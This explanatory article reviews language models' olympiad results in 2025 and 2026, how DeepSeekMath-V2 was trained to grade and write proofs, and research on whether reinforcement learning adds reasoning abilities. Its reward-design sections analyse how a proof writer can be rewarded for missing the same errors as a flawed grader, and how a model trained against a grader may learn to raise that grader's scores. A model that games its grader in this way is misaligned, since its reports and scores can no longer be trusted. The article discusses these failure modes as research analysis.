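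## Gold medals and perfect scores by language models at the mathematical olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad write proofs in ordinary language. People mark them, because no machine can check such a proof as strictly as a contest server can test a program by running it. In 2024, AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, where a program could check them. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems as the contestants did, answered in prose and reached gold-medal scores. A year later, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores for their models.

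### Two scores of 35 in 2025

Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model pursues several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 of 42 points, using the same criteria as for the pupils. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, confirmed the score and said that the markers found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". The coordinators graded the solutions but did not validate the model or how the company ran it, so the claims that Gemini worked straight from the official problem texts and kept to the 4.5-hour limit come only from Google DeepMind.

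The Express Tribune reports that the olympiad first coordinated officially with AI developers in 2025. OpenAI's experimental model also scored 35, but OpenAI chose its own markers. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher whom Willison quotes, says the model had two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and that three former olympiad medallists marked each proof independently.

Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's entry, objected that these markers had not used the official guidelines, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* Wei had said when announcing the result that all three agreed on the scores. Guidelines matter most for partial credit, since a complete proof should earn seven points under any scheme. But OpenAI's score of 35 was exactly the gold threshold, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026). If an official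 marker had deducted one point for a gap in a proof, OpenAI would have scored a silver.

Both models solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. Only six of the 630 contestants fully solved Problem 6, according to Willison's blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The models reached the level of a gold medallist, but every human gold medallist scored at least as many points, and five contestants had a perfect score of 42.

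Neither company published its training method. Luong and Lockhart say the team used new reinforcement learning techniques that can draw on more data about multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. The team also gave Gemini access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on olympiad problems to its instructions. Luong and Lockhart thank 50 experts for supplying data and evaluations.

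OpenAI disclosed less. Wei credits general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing at test time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports the company's claim that it had not trained the model specifically on olympiad tasks. The general training data may still have included old olympiad problems. Neither company explained how it decided which proofs to reward during training.

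Human-written instructions can greatly improve a model's results even without more training. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes prompts that make a model check and revise its own proofs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, this procedure solved five of the six problems. The same models scored only 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when the experimenters picked the best of 32 answers. Extra computing may explain part of the gap, but the models could clearly do much more than their first answers suggested.

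### Two scores of 42 in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai in July. Huawei announced a perfect 42 points for its system Celia, and Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote, announced the same score for dots-note-3.0. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes Xiaohongshu as saying that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the olympiad's official judging process. Seven of the 666 contestants also scored 42. Two of them, Alexander Wang and Liam Reddy, were on the US team, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

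Jurnalul reports that the companies received the problems only after the pupils had finished. They had to submit solutions by a fixed deadline, without helping their systems. The deadline may have allowed more time than the pupils' two sessions.

*Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu calls its result "officially certified". The public evidence for both perfect scores consists of the companies' announcements and press coverage of them. The claims are plausible, since the olympiad's markers did read AI entries in 2026, but the evidence for them is weaker than for Google DeepMind's 2025 score, which the olympiad's president vouched for by name.

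The model that Xiaohongshu later released is also slightly different from the one that earned the score. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) described dots-note-3.0 as still in beta, and the company released a preview version on 14 August. Van Weelie notes that a branch of that model earned the olympiad score, running inside a special program that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. OpenAI's model worked without tools in 2025, so the rise from 35 to 42 doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

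NVIDIA also officially entered its Nemotron system. It scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold of 29, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The threshold was six points higher in 2025, which suggests that the 2026 exam was harder.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported four more perfect scores on the 2026 problems, for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and a system from Axiom Math. These scores are much weaker evidence than official marks. Das ran the test outside the contest, and Jurnalul reports that agents built on Claude marked the proofs, so one Claude model was in effect marking another's proofs.

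*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful test of five models on the same problems, which became public after all five had finished training. A complete proof earned 7 points, and a proof with any essential step unproved earned 0. A leading model other than the one that wrote the proof checked each run, and three past olympiad medallists reviewed those checks. The test compared each developer's own coding agent with AutoFyn, a program that organises a model's work on long tasks.

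Claude Fable 5 solved every problem under both programs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.0 points higher under AutoFyn than in OpenAI's coding agent, so its score in that agent was at most 40 out of 42. GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 under AutoFyn, with no change to the model. But AutoFyn did not get the models below the top level through Problem 3, which they failed in all 18 of their runs.

| Olympiad | System | Points of 42 | Who marked the proofs |
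|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | The olympiad's coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | The olympiad's markers, according to press reports |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | The olympiad's markers, according to the company |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | The olympiad's markers |
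| 2026 | Claude Fable 5, in the AutoFyn test | 42 | Another AI model, with three past medallists reviewing |
| 2026 | Four systems in Das's test | 42 | Agents built on Claude |

The evidence for a perfect score by Claude Fable 5 is fairly good, because two separate tests agree. The tests disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because they differed in marking or in the programs around the model. Seven pupils also scored 42, the maximum, so even if every model's score of 42 is right, the exam can't show whether any model is better than those pupils.

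### Why prose proofs are hard to reward

Suppose a problem asks for the largest integer that divides n³ − n for every whole number n. The answer is 6. The expression equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so 6 always divides the product. No larger integer works, because n³ − n equals 6 when n = 2.

A careless solver could instead calculate n³ − n for n = 2, 3 and 4, get 6, 24 and 60, see that their largest common divisor is 6, and stop there. A program that compares final answers would reward both solutions equally. If the problem had said "prove that 6 divides n³ − n", the program would have had no final answer to compare.

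Rewarding final answers can make a model better at mathematics, but Shao and colleagues argue that it doesn't teach the model to judge proofs. They report that models trained this way often write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs with obvious flaws. To reward the argument itself, a developer can translate it into Lean or train a model to grade it. DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues built at the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained using the second method.

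### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to mark and write proofs

The work started with human marks and then relied on them less and less.

1. **Marked proofs.** Shao and colleagues collected their 17,503 problems mainly from olympiads, team selection tests and problems since 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. A variant of DeepSeek's general reasoning model wrote proofs for them. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Experts then marked a random sample as 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues don't report how many proofs the experts marked.

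2. **The grader.** A second version of the language model learned to list a proof's faults and then give a mark. Its reward depended on how close its mark came to the expert's. It earned nothing if it left out the list or the mark.

3. **The check on the grader.** A second grader, trained on experts' marks for the first one's reports, checked that the listed faults were real. The researchers multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score. If the first grader correctly gave a flawed proof 0 but named a fault that wasn't there, its reward could fall from 1 to 0.

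4. **The proof writer.** The proof-writing model started as a copy of the trained grader and practised on the same 17,503 problems. The grader's mark for each proof supplied most of the reward.

5. **New marks.** As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to find. The researchers used its new proofs to train the grader further, then used the improved grader to train the proof writer again.

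The check in the third step raised the average quality score of the grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks remained as accurate as before. But the second grader gave these quality scores, and training had rewarded the first grader for getting high scores from it. Some of the rise could therefore come from reports that score higher without being better.

The fourth step had a further complication. When the researchers asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made the proof writer mark its own work and rewarded it for marking accurately:

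R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the grader's mark for the proof, s′ is the mark that the proof writer gives itself, and m is the quality of its written self-assessment, as judged in the same way as the grader's reports. The reward is 0 if the answer doesn't follow the required format. With the highest possible value of m, the formula gives these rewards:

| Grader's mark | Proof writer's own mark | Highest possible reward |
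|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A proof-writing model can receive a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it rates the proof as worthless, but it receives nothing if it rates the same proof as perfect. A correct proof receives a much higher reward, so the model does best by looking for faults and fixing them before it answers.

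This works only where the grader is right. Suppose the grader misses an error and gives a flawed proof a score of 1. A proof writer that detects the error and scores its proof 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that also misses the error can get up to 1. In such cases, training rewards the model for missing the same errors as the grader. Training against Lean doesn't have this effect, because Lean would reject the flawed step regardless of the model's own assessment.

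### Replacing the experts' marks

At first, experts marked the new proofs too, using several of the grader's reports to identify possible faults. Their experience suggested that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this difference to automate the marking.

The grader reads each new proof n times and writes a report each time. For every report that finds a fault, the checking model judges m times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides. If at least k of the reports with the lowest mark are upheld, the proof receives that mark. If no reported fault is confirmed, it receives 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. They say the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure for the agreement.

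Repeated reading helps with faults that the grader detects only occasionally. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a fault on each reading, the chance that 64 independent readings all miss it is 0.9^64, or about one in 850. If the grader can't detect the fault at all, more readings won't help. The flawed proof then enters the training data with full marks and reinforces the grader's mistake.

DeepSeekMath-V2 also graded its proofs repeatedly when solving contest problems. It began by writing 64 proofs and grading each one 64 times. In every round, it took the 64 proofs with the highest average grades, paired each with eight of the grading reports on it, and wrote a revised proof for each pair, making 512 new proofs per round. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 gradings or after 16 rounds, so it could produce more than 8,000 proofs for one problem.

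### The contest scores of DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical experts marked the best proof for each contest problem:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

Both olympiad results were at gold level. On the Putnam, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 of 120 points, losing two points for minor errors in one solution. The best human contestant scored 90.

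DeepSeek's system scored 28 points more than the best contestant on the 2024 Putnam. Perfect olympiad scores can't show such a lead, because some contestants got them too. But the conditions on the Putnam were unequal. Contestants have six hours and can't write thousands of drafts. The problems had also been public for almost a year when DeepSeek published its result, so the model's training text may have included solutions. The result shows that the system can produce nearly perfect answers to this exam, but not that it would have beaten the contestants under their rules.

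The contests also tested the grader. The proofs for all 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 readings, and the experts accepted them. On the problems it failed to solve, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. These results support the grader's judgments, but 20 problems are too few to establish a low error rate.

Other comparisons are less convincing because DeepSeek's own grader marked the proofs. It scored DeepSeekMath-V2 above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league. Only DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained against that grader, so it may have learned what raises the grader's scores as well as how to prove theorems.

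Humans have graded models' proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems assembled by researchers at Google DeepMind. DeepSeekMath-V2 did better on the 30 easier problems than the version of Deep Think that had won gold. Shao and colleagues describe it as competitive on the 30 harder ones, but acknowledge that the hardest olympiad-level problems remain difficult for it.

### Where AI graders were too generous

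NVIDIA's 2026 entry provides an outside check on learned graders, because the olympiad's own markers read the same proofs. During the contest, the Nemotron system used an internal grader to decide which proofs were good enough. A separate jury of models also marked every proof that had improved the system's internal score. The jury's marks closely matched the internal grader's, which *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* takes as evidence that the internal grader was reliable.

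At the contest deadline, however, both models gave the system about 32 points, while the official score was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which the system failed to solve. The models awarded its proofs on those problems about four points in total, while the olympiad's markers gave them one point each. The system must therefore have earned all 28 points available on the other four problems.

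An error of two points in 42 is small, but all of it was on the two unsolved problems. A grader's judgment matters most in training on such problems, since a model learns little from problems it already solves every time. Both sets of AI graders made the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. Models trained on similar text may overlook the same gaps.

Part of the disagreement may be about marking rules rather than mathematics. The jury had no access to the official marking schemes, which determine how much an incomplete proof earns. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reproduces instructions for a grading model that uses such a scheme. A complete and rigorous proof earns 7 points, and one with a sound core argument but minor errors or small gaps earns 6. An attempt earns 1 point for substantial progress only if the grading guidelines explicitly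 name that progress. Other partial results generally earn nothing, even if they are true and useful.

Someone who knows which steps lead to a solution has to write these grading guidelines for each problem. Without them, a grader must guess how close an incomplete proof is to being finished. Complete proofs don't require this guess, so a grader could be good at recognising them and still give failed attempts inaccurate rewards.

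### Which human inputs the olympiad models used

| Human input | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the starting model learned from people | A general language model, fine-tuned on mathematical and coding examples | A general Gemini model | A general language model, with undisclosed training data |
| The training problems | 17,503 contest problems | Problem-solving and theorem-proving data of undisclosed size | Not disclosed |
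| The translation into checkable form | None | None | None |
| The verifier | A learned grader, trained at first on experts' marks | Not disclosed, but 50 experts supplied data and evaluations | Not disclosed |
| Help at test time | Written marking rules and a search procedure designed by people | General hints, and possibly the curated solutions | No tools or internet, and more computing |

The entry for Google DeepMind's curated solutions is uncertain because Luong and Lockhart don't say whether Gemini studied them in training or could consult them during the exam. The hints were certainly part of Gemini's instructions. They were general advice, so they were much weaker help than a hint about a particular problem.

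Working in ordinary language removed the third input, since nobody had to translate the problems into Lean, as people had done for AlphaProof. It also made it possible to use problems that Mathlib can barely express. But the fourth input grew, because DeepSeek's experts had to show a model, proof by proof, what a good argument looks like. Lean's developers and Mathlib's contributors, by contrast, had built a checker that works for any correctly stated theorem. Automatic marks later reduced the new human work needed, but they still followed the experts' standard.

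These models also relied heavily on the first input. Before it was trained on any expert marks, the grader could already parse mathematical prose, recognise common arguments and write plausible criticism, because it had been trained on human text and the fine-tuning examples. AlphaZero started with none of these abilities, and its reward came from the rules of the game, which persuasive writing could not affect.

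### First Proof and research mathematics

Contest problems have known solutions that a good student can find within hours. In February 2026, OpenAI tested a model on First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematical research. Leading experts had written the problems and already solved them, so a correct proof from the model would not have been the first. At least two of the problems had been open for years before the experts solved them.

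OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) states that, based on feedback from experts, at least five of the model's proofs (for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. Several others were still under review. OpenAI also suggests that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week. By that standard, the model did work that requires specialists but did not exceed what a group of them could do. The attempt came five months before the perfect olympiad scores, so it is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

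OpenAI at first believed that its proof for Problem 2 was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official First Proof commentary and further analysis by outside readers. A mathematician checking a Lean proof such as AxiomProver's needs to read only the statement and its definitions, but somebody has to follow the whole argument of a research proof written in prose, and few people may be qualified to do so.

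## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out what pretraining supplied

The language models that won gold at the mathematical olympiad had trained on human mathematics before reinforcement learning began. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which had no pretraining, they could have gained their ability in either stage of training. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how much reinforcement learning contributes.

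### Two positions and a test

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes correct answers more likely on problems the base model could already solve. Others argue that it also makes new problems solvable. The distinction depends on what "could" means, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve any problem that has a written solution. Researchers therefore fix a number of attempts, k, and compare the base and trained models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

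Suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.05 and problem B with probability 0.01, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.

| Average over A and B | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| pass@256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model is 15 times as good. The base model overtakes it at 28 attempts. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

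In an experiment these probabilities are unknown, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. When k equals n, each problem simply counts as solved or unsolved, which leaves room for luck. The base model in the example would fail all 256 attempts at B about 8% of the time.

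### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The number of attempts per problem, k, generally went up to 128 on the larger benchmarks and to 1,024 on AIME.

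The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

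Programming problems gave a similar result, and guesswork can hardly produce a program that passes a full set of tests. In one range of problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

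| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The gain at one attempt is much larger than the loss at 256, and the loss doesn't appear in every run. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model at pass@256. Their conclusion that base models solve more problems at large k is therefore too general, although none of these runs clearly expanded what the model could solve.

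Part of the pattern arises because training makes a model's answers more alike, so extra attempts help less. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model sample more randomly, to match the base model's variety, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. For this they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text y of T tokens written in answer to a problem x:

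PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token a probability of one half on average. The base model gave the trained model's answers about the same probability as the likelier of its own. But the test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide an improbable step that is decisive. If a model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million and every other token a probability of 1, the perplexity is only 1.014.

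Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k tested. A model of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems, but this one learned from R1's solutions rather than from rewards.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, a program that guessed at random would get at least one correct answer on about 64% of the problems. Language models guess much better than that, so a high pass@k in mathematics doesn't prove that a model can solve the problems.

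Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, which checks only the final answer, the base model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

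Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning. They found sound reasoning for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved. But they had first removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could sometimes guess the answer, so their check is weak evidence of how much guessing raises scores on the full exam.

One of the answers they print as correct also supports Wen and colleagues' point. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four kinds of possession. The model sets up a suitable equation, but adds the four ownership totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another sum to 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it gets the correct answer of 73.

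A weakness of CoT-Pass@K is that it relies on a learned grader to judge the reasoning, because there are too many answers for people to read. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, ran it several times on each answer, and checked some of its judgments by hand. The gap remained whether they required one favourable judgment, a majority or all of them. But repeated judgments don't remove a consistent bias, and the grader could favour the trained model's writing style.

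The trained model also showed no advantage on Minerva, perhaps because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. On MATH500 and another easier set, the base model reached sound solutions within a few attempts, so training could add little.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in 20% of its answers. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The simplest form of GRPO subtracts this average from each answer's reward, so answers with sound reasoning score 0.9 − 0.26 = +0.64 on average and those with flawed reasoning score 0.1 − 0.26 = −0.16. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common. The argument fails where a flawed method reaches the right answer more often than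 a sound one. It also assumes that the model already reasons soundly some of the time, so it is compatible with the view that training only makes existing abilities more reliable.

### Gains and losses during longer training

The runs that Yue and colleagues examined may have been too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) suggested that earlier experiments had often stayed within one field, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model could explore. It tested longer reinforcement learning and, according to Wen and colleagues, found new reasoning patterns but also a loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, an NVIDIA model whose developers reported better pass@k for k up to 1,024.

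An average can hide new abilities if the model loses old ones at the same time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that during ordinary training the model became able to solve some that it had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, losses on other problems offset more of these gains. When the experimenters restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updates from problems that the model solved more often could lower pass@256.

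*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model loses the ability to solve, as well as its final score. The paper's own training method does better mainly by preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. It doesn't enable the model to solve new problems, for which the paper recommends methods such as distillation, search or a curriculum.

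The two positions are also less opposed than they seem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making known steps more reliable can bring a long solution within reach. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.6. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so pass@256 is about 1%. If practice on shorter problems raises the chance per step to 0.9 without teaching any new kind of step, the model solves the long problem 12% of the time, and pass@256 is practically 100%.

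### A curriculum with a few teacher solutions

A model learns nothing from a problem in ordinary reinforcement learning if every answer in the group fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such problems usable through three rounds of training, each with three steps.

1. The model attempted every training problem up to 256 times, in three separate runs, to show how many attempts it needed for a first success.
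2. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the first model solved rarely or never, and the first model trained to imitate them.
3. Reinforcement learning continued on a range of problems hard enough to extend the model's abilities but including enough solvable ones to earn rewards.

Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems by 9.8 percentage points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained version solved 226 of these. It also failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

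The experiment shows that a little outside help can make a large difference, but not that rewards alone would have been enough. Cai and colleagues give no results for a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unclear. The model may also have been able to solve some of the 226 problems before this training. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will sometimes fail all 256 attempts and then succeed when tested again.

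There are also problems with the measurements. One of the five starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 with one attempt, though Wen and colleagues had considered it good enough to judge other models' reasoning on harder problems. The test conditions may have lowered its score, for example by cutting off long answers, and training may have taught it to cope with them. The paper's figures for another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are inconsistent. Its benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper reports 86. The average rise of 9.8 points doesn't depend on that count, so it is more reliable.

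### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in 2025, is the best-known case of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, without the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. Wen and colleagues recount that the model did remarkably well on the 2024 AIME and that its answers grew longer during training, though no one had asked for this. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

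This was close to learning from scores alone, but it began with DeepSeek-V3, a very large model pretrained on text. DeepSeek reported that the same approach didn't work well on a 32-billion-parameter model, and that distillation was much more effective there. The size of the base model can't be the whole explanation, because the DAPO team later claimed better results from the same 32-billion-parameter model with an improved training procedure. The team reported over 50% accuracy with one attempt for the resulting model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, but Wen and colleagues reached about 44% when they repeated the training.

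Even a model's tendency to check its own work may come from pretraining. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found this behaviour in base models. In the problem about the 900 residents, for example, the base Qwen model calculates a negative number of people, rejects this as impossible and starts again.

### Rewards that carry no information

If reinforcement learning teaches mathematics, then rewarding answers at random should teach nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. (This is a different team from the one that built DeepSeekMath-V2.) The first version of *Spurious Rewards* gives these gains on MATH500:

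| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. They contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement on this benchmark must have come from something already in the model. The experimenters attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Random updates therefore tend to reinforce what the model already does most, which for this model included reasoning in computer code.

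Another explanation is benchmark contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined this in Qwen2.5. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in any model's pretraining data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards also lost most of their effect on the 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such rewards prompt the model to recall stored answers instead of reasoning.

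*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that uninformative rewards can help even where contamination isn't the cause. Early tests found little or no benefit for Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from another developer, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports large gains for both. In one experiment, each training input was an instruction to solve a mathematics problem followed by random tokens, and the rewards were also random. OLMo 2's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. Neither the inputs nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so this is strong evidence that training can draw out an ability the model already had.

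Contamination also complicates the pass@k comparisons. A base model that has seen a problem may recall the solution in one of its many attempts, and so appear already able to solve problems of that kind. Most of the models Yue and colleagues tested are from the Qwen2.5 family, but the curves also crossed for Llama, so memorisation is unlikely to be the only cause.

### Training 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, approached the question by limiting how much training could change. They kept all of the model's 7.6 billion parameters fixed and added a small adjustable correction to each weight matrix W:

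W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and represent its strongest directions. The matrices P are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v, which many parts of the network share. Reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

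Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so it must already have had almost everything it needed, and training adjusted how it used this. The size of the gain is less certain, because a second comparison in the same paper, using another team's baseline scores, puts the model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training. Harder problems are a better test. Across six benchmarks, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 parameters (26 bytes) were trained, and to 55.2% with full training, so the 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the full improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, training 196 parameters gave less than a third of the improvement from full training.

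Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed more parameters than Qwen for the same task, and suggested that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning adds abilities on problems with long solutions, since a tiny change that makes every step more reliable could let a model solve problems it couldn't before.

Studies of the inside of the network also point to small changes. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring together information from different places in the text. Distillation and supervised fine-tuning brought many new heads into use, while GRPO settled on a few. When the researchers strengthened some of GRPO's heads by 30% in the untrained model, its score on one mathematics benchmark rose from 56 to 60, but its scores on two others fell.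 *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise found that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors.

### From small open models to the medal winners

Wen and colleagues note that most studies use models of at most 32 billion parameters because reinforcement learning is expensive. The long run that Yue and colleagues followed lasted 450 steps and used 2,000 training problems, far less training than ByteDance's Lean prover or AlphaProof received.

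Reinforcement learning could add either less or more to larger models. A stronger base model can already solve more problems, which leaves less for training to add. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller changes to come close to their best performance. But a stronger model occasionally succeeds on harder problems, so it can earn rewards on problems from which a small model would learn nothing.

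The closest evidence from a large system is Harmonic's comparison of Aristotle with and without extra training on its own attempts. The extra training improved the results, and lucky guesses can't explain the gain because Lean checked the proofs. But both versions had the same search budget, and the one without the extra training might have caught up if given a much larger budget.

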